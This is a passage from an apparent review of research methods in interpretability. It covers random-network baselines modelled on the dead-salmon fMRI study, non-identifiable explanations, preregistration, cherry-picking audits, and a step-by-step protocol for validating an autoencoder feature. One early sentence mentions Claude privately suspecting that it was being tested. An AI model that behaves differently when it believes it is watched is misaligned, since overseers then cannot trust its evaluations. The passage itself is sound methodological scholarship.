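The cases differ most in whether a right answer existed. A program can look up which of six words is the intruder, how strongly a photograph excites a unit, or whether a character belongs to the Arabic script. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people who study networks can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, which no biologist can do. But these measurements don't show what the activations mean. To check a meaning, researchers needed an outside fact, such as a character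 code, or a model in which somebody had planted the answer, such as a secret word. They had neither for Claude's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested.

The cases also support different kinds of claims. The Arabic feature, the bridge feature and the route from Dallas to Austin support existence claims, and researchers tested each of them in several ways. The random samples of topics, image units, BERT neurons and autoencoder features bear on prevalence, but researchers gave each item only a quick test, such as a choice between two photographs or a look at ten sentences. The best evidence therefore concerns readings that people picked because they were clear. A random feature with a good automated score might not pass the tests that the Arabic feature passed.

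### The salmon and the random network

The dead salmon mentioned in the argument over autoencoders comes from a real experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels (small blocks of volume). Sixteen voxels passed a significance threshold of 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

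At that threshold, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance alone, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together because they share noise. In a typical scan of 130,000 voxels, about 130 would pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random parameters and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than guessing.

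The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. That result was pure chance, and a correction removed it. The activations of a random BERT do contain information about sentiment, because random layers still pass on a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains. The probe detects information that is really there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

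Méloux and colleagues propose a test for this error. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score T, such as the probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes B randomised copies of the network, applies exactly the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The p-value is calculated the same way as for a lineup. With 20 copies, it is 1/21, or 0.048, if the trained network does better than all of them, and 3/21, or 0.14, if two copies do as well or better.

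They tried it with 20 copies on three kinds of probe:

- For sentiment, with 1,000 film review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the randomised copies, although the gap grew in the later layers.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the final layers of a small Pythia model passed. Here the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the layers had added to them.

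The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. A trained network that has to outperform all 20 copies can fail because one copy scores well by chance, and the growing gap suggests that the later layers do add something. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test a very low bar, but it is still much better than comparing a probe with guessing, a test that every layer would have passed.

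### When several explanations fit

They regard the random network as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that the data often fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data. If you know only that two numbers add up to 5, the numbers are not identifiable, because they could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, and hearing the sum again doesn't help. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard the researchers have set.

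Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. It could check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and answer "yes" if it finds either. Both methods are right for all four settings of the switches, so we can't tell from the answers which one the network uses.

Inspecting a network's internals may not settle which mechanism it uses, either. Suppose the network contains two routes to the answer and outputs "yes" if either route does. A researcher who keeps only the first route still gets perfect answers, and so does one who keeps only the second. Each can report having found the mechanism. Switching off one route changes nothing, so they might even conclude that the route doesn't matter.

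That network is imaginary, but three of the four people who wrote the salmon paper had already trained a real one on the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found 85 parts of the network that computed the right answers on their own. On average, the neurons in each part could be interpreted as logical steps in more than 500 consistent ways. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps even under interventions. Each algorithm had perfect matches in several places.

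A task with only four possible inputs puts very few constraints on an explanation, and a language model handles far more inputs. But a large network also has more room for different ways to compute the same output, so it isn't obvious that explanations are better constrained in larger networks.

More varied data can resolve some of these ambiguities. The labels "coffee" and "words containing 'coff'" fit the same top examples, and the word "coffin" distinguished between them. Duplicate routes are harder to resolve, because an experimenter has to think of switching off both at once. Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a mild example of a duplicate route.

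Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues don't think a network has one correct explanation. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Once those choices are fixed, which explanation does best is an objective matter, and researchers should report every explanation that ties for best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations have a definite target, the network's own computation, and are faithful only if their steps match the activations layer by layer. Their standard would rightly reject an account that leaves out one of two routes. But someone still has to decide which activations correspond to which step, and in the small network that choice had many perfect solutions.

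### Close observation and falsifiable hypotheses

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defends close observation with an earlier version of the Haiku study's microscope argument. It suggests that interpretability researchers could study a network as biologists study an organism, instead of relying on benchmarks or user studies. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings that included the first picture of a cell, and the discovery of cells needed no statistics.

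Olah and Jermyn (2024) develop the argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. (Adam Jermyn had rated the 2023 autoencoder features.) They say that people in a young field don't know which hypotheses to compare. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed every explanation they could think of for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Single numbers can also mislead people who don't yet know what those numbers measure. Olah and Jermyn's team tried a change to autoencoder training that looked promising on summary statistics, but when they inspected the features, they found that the statistics had misled them.

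They propose trusting an observation when it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise, an artefact of the measurement or a product of some other source. In one of their examples, from InceptionV1, the weights that connect an early curve-detecting unit to a later one are themselves arranged in a curve. They argue that such a pattern would be notable even if someone had picked it out of hundreds of dull ones.

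This is a good defence of existence claims, but nearly all the difficulty is in ruling out other sources. Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps fail here. Readable features can fail too, and nobody could have discovered that without an untrained network. The curve-shaped weights are better evidence because they don't depend on any input, and freshly randomised weights wouldn't form a curve.

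Leavitt and Morcos take the opposite side. They think the field relies too much on intuitions built from individual examples, and that this has already produced "illusory progress and misleading conclusions". They want hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

Such an experiment is a better test the less likely a false hypothesis is to survive it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends severe tests, and suggests judging them by how likely the method is to reveal that the supposed mechanism is absent when it is. Someone with no understanding of an image unit still picks the right one of two photographs half the time, so a single correct answer is a very weak test. But a wrong account of the Dallas prompt would very rarely have led to "Sacramento".

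The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *Zoom In* accepts falsifiability as the standard and claims that small circuits meet it, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. It describes its evidence that the same features recur across networks as anecdotal. The camps still disagree about how much a striking observation can establish before anyone has tested it. Such an observation can sometimes support a claim that something exists, but never a claim about how common it is.

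### Deciding before looking

Readers of a finished paper may be unable to spot cherry-picking. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that even an auditor with the code may be unable to detect it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's data that would have changed a model's decision. In their fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income and two more years of work would have secured the loan, but doesn't mention that being a man would also have been enough.

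They imitated such a bank with a model trained on personal records. In half of their runs, the program that searches for explanations could change any feature. In the other half, it could not change sensitive ones such as sex and marital status. They scored the explanations by the number of features changed, averaged over 500 people, with fewer changes counting as better. In 25 of 100 paired runs, hiding the sensitive features led to better scores, even though it left the program fewer options. This can happen because the program stops at the first explanation that works, and its results depend heavily on its random choices.

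A small audit can miss cherry-picking. In another example, none of the first ten explanations showed signs of it, but eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include no such explanations 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

These experiments used tables of personal data, not learned representations, but a researcher who studies features has at least as much freedom. The feature, dataset, layer, steering strength and label wording they choose can all change the result. Rerunning the published code confirms that the reported result is possible, but doesn't show what happened in the runs the researcher left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour constraints set in advance, such as a fixed list of random seeds, over trying to detect cherry-picking later.

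Researchers usually set their criteria for success by preregistration, recording them along with their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that prior commitment is needed when another attempt takes almost no money or effort, because little else then restrains researchers from repeating an experiment. This responds to the objection that anyone can now simply run more experiments on AI systems. The paper also argues that preregistration need not prevent lucky discoveries, since researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploration. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register it afterwards, though a public record makes that riskier.

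Modgil (2026) made such a commitment in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, a study of small networks trained on simulations of swirling fluids. Modgil fixed the criteria and the analysis code in advance and opened each set of test data once. The first hypothesis was that a network trained to predict the flow would organise its representation around physical quantities better than an untrained one. The hypothesis failed, and for the fluid's energy it could not have succeeded, because the untrained network already had a direction that correlated with energy at 0.948.

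A later study looked for directions that control how the flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls. The method found such a direction in three of five new networks. The plan had required four, so Modgil reports the hypothesis as only partially supported. Without the plan, the same result could easily have been reported as success in "most networks". In exploratory work, Modgil also found a direction from which the energy division could be read almost perfectly, but moving the activation along it changed nothing in the output.

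Modgil worked alone, nobody reviewed the plans beforehand, and the networks were tiny compared with language models. But the approach can also be used with language models. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of autoencoder features in Gemma, fixed its hypotheses, decision rule and analysis before anyone inspected the measurements. The plan changed once, to correct an error, before there were any experimental data, and the change is on record.

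Researchers' individual discipline doesn't give outsiders a way to compare studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines on a public platform, where researchers would also post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. Their first examples are checks for common mistakes: random or complete slices of data to prevent cherry-picking, null baselines to supply missing sanity checks, new data to guard against illusions, and interventions to test claims that rest on correlation.

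They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and they describe their guidelines as still too general. For example, "use a null baseline" lets the researcher choose whichever baseline is easiest to beat. A language model's features may look impressive compared with random sentences, less impressive compared with random directions, and no better than an untrained network's features on an automated score.

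### A protocol for one feature

Suppose a researcher is studying an autoencoder feature in a language model, and the feature's top examples from web pages all seem to be refund requests. The following steps combine the precautions from the eight cases. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Sample at random. Draw 50 passages from all those on web pages that activate the feature, however weakly, and read them alongside the top 20. If the two lists look different, the label has to describe the random one, or the claim has to be limited to strong activations.
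2. Freeze the label. Write down what counts (a request for money back) and what doesn't (a complaint without one). Add at least one rival label, such as "the word 'refund'". Record these with a date, together with the criteria for success and the layer and strengths for step 6. Anyone who changes the label later needs new test data.
3. Go to a second source. From a collection of emails that played no part in step 1, draw 60 random passages that activate the feature and 60 that don't. Ask someone who can't see the activations to collect 30 more emails that fit the label, including some that never use the word "refund". The share of these that activate the feature is an estimate of its sensitivity.
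4. Rate blind. Add 60 emails that activate a random direction, with a threshold that makes it active as often as the feature. Shuffle all 180 passages, and have three people judge whether each one fits the label without knowing which group it came from. Report how often they agree.
5. Try untrained networks. Train the same kind of autoencoder on 19 randomised copies of the network. In each, use the web pages to find the feature that fits the frozen label best, then score it on the emails. A random feature from each copy would be too weak an opponent, because the researcher also picked the original from thousands. If the original beats all 19, p is 1/20.
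6. Intervene. On prompts that have nothing to do with refunds, raise the feature within its normal range first, and only then beyond it. Do the same with random directions at equal strength, and have people who don't know which is which look for refunds in the output. Then switch the feature off on real requests and check whether the model handles them worse.
7. Report every case. List all the features, labels, layers and strengths that the researcher tried, including failures. The more of them there were, the more would have passed by chance.

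Suppose the raters accept all 60 emails that activated the feature. If the label is wrong for a fraction f of activations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)⁶⁰. For f = 5%, that chance is 0.046, so the researcher can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. A single failure in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. These limits hold only if the cases were chosen at random, and only for emails like those in the collection.

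The costs in this table are rough estimates for one feature:

| Step | Error it can catch | Where it comes from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A label that fits only the top examples | The 2023 autoencoder rating; Lan and colleagues | One run over the text, an hour of reading |
| Frozen label | Changing the label to fit the result | The Haiku studies; Modgil | An hour of writing, and no free second attempt |
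| Second source | A label that holds in one corpus | The BERT neuron study; Lan and colleagues | Another dataset and another run |
| Blind raters | Seeing patterns in anything | The BERT neuron study | 90 minutes per person, at half a minute per passage |
| Untrained networks | Crediting training with structure in the text | Heap and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues | 19 more autoencoders, by far the most computing |
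| Intervention | A feature that the model doesn't use as labelled | The steering studies; Lan and colleagues | A few hundred short runs and more rating |
| Full report | Cherry-picking | Hinns and colleagues; Lan and colleagues | A careful log, and publishing one's failures |

Modgil's three studies together took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. Training 19 autoencoders on a large language model would take far more, and few people will do it for a single feature. Researchers can reuse the same randomised copies for many features, or skip the step and give up the claim that training created the feature.
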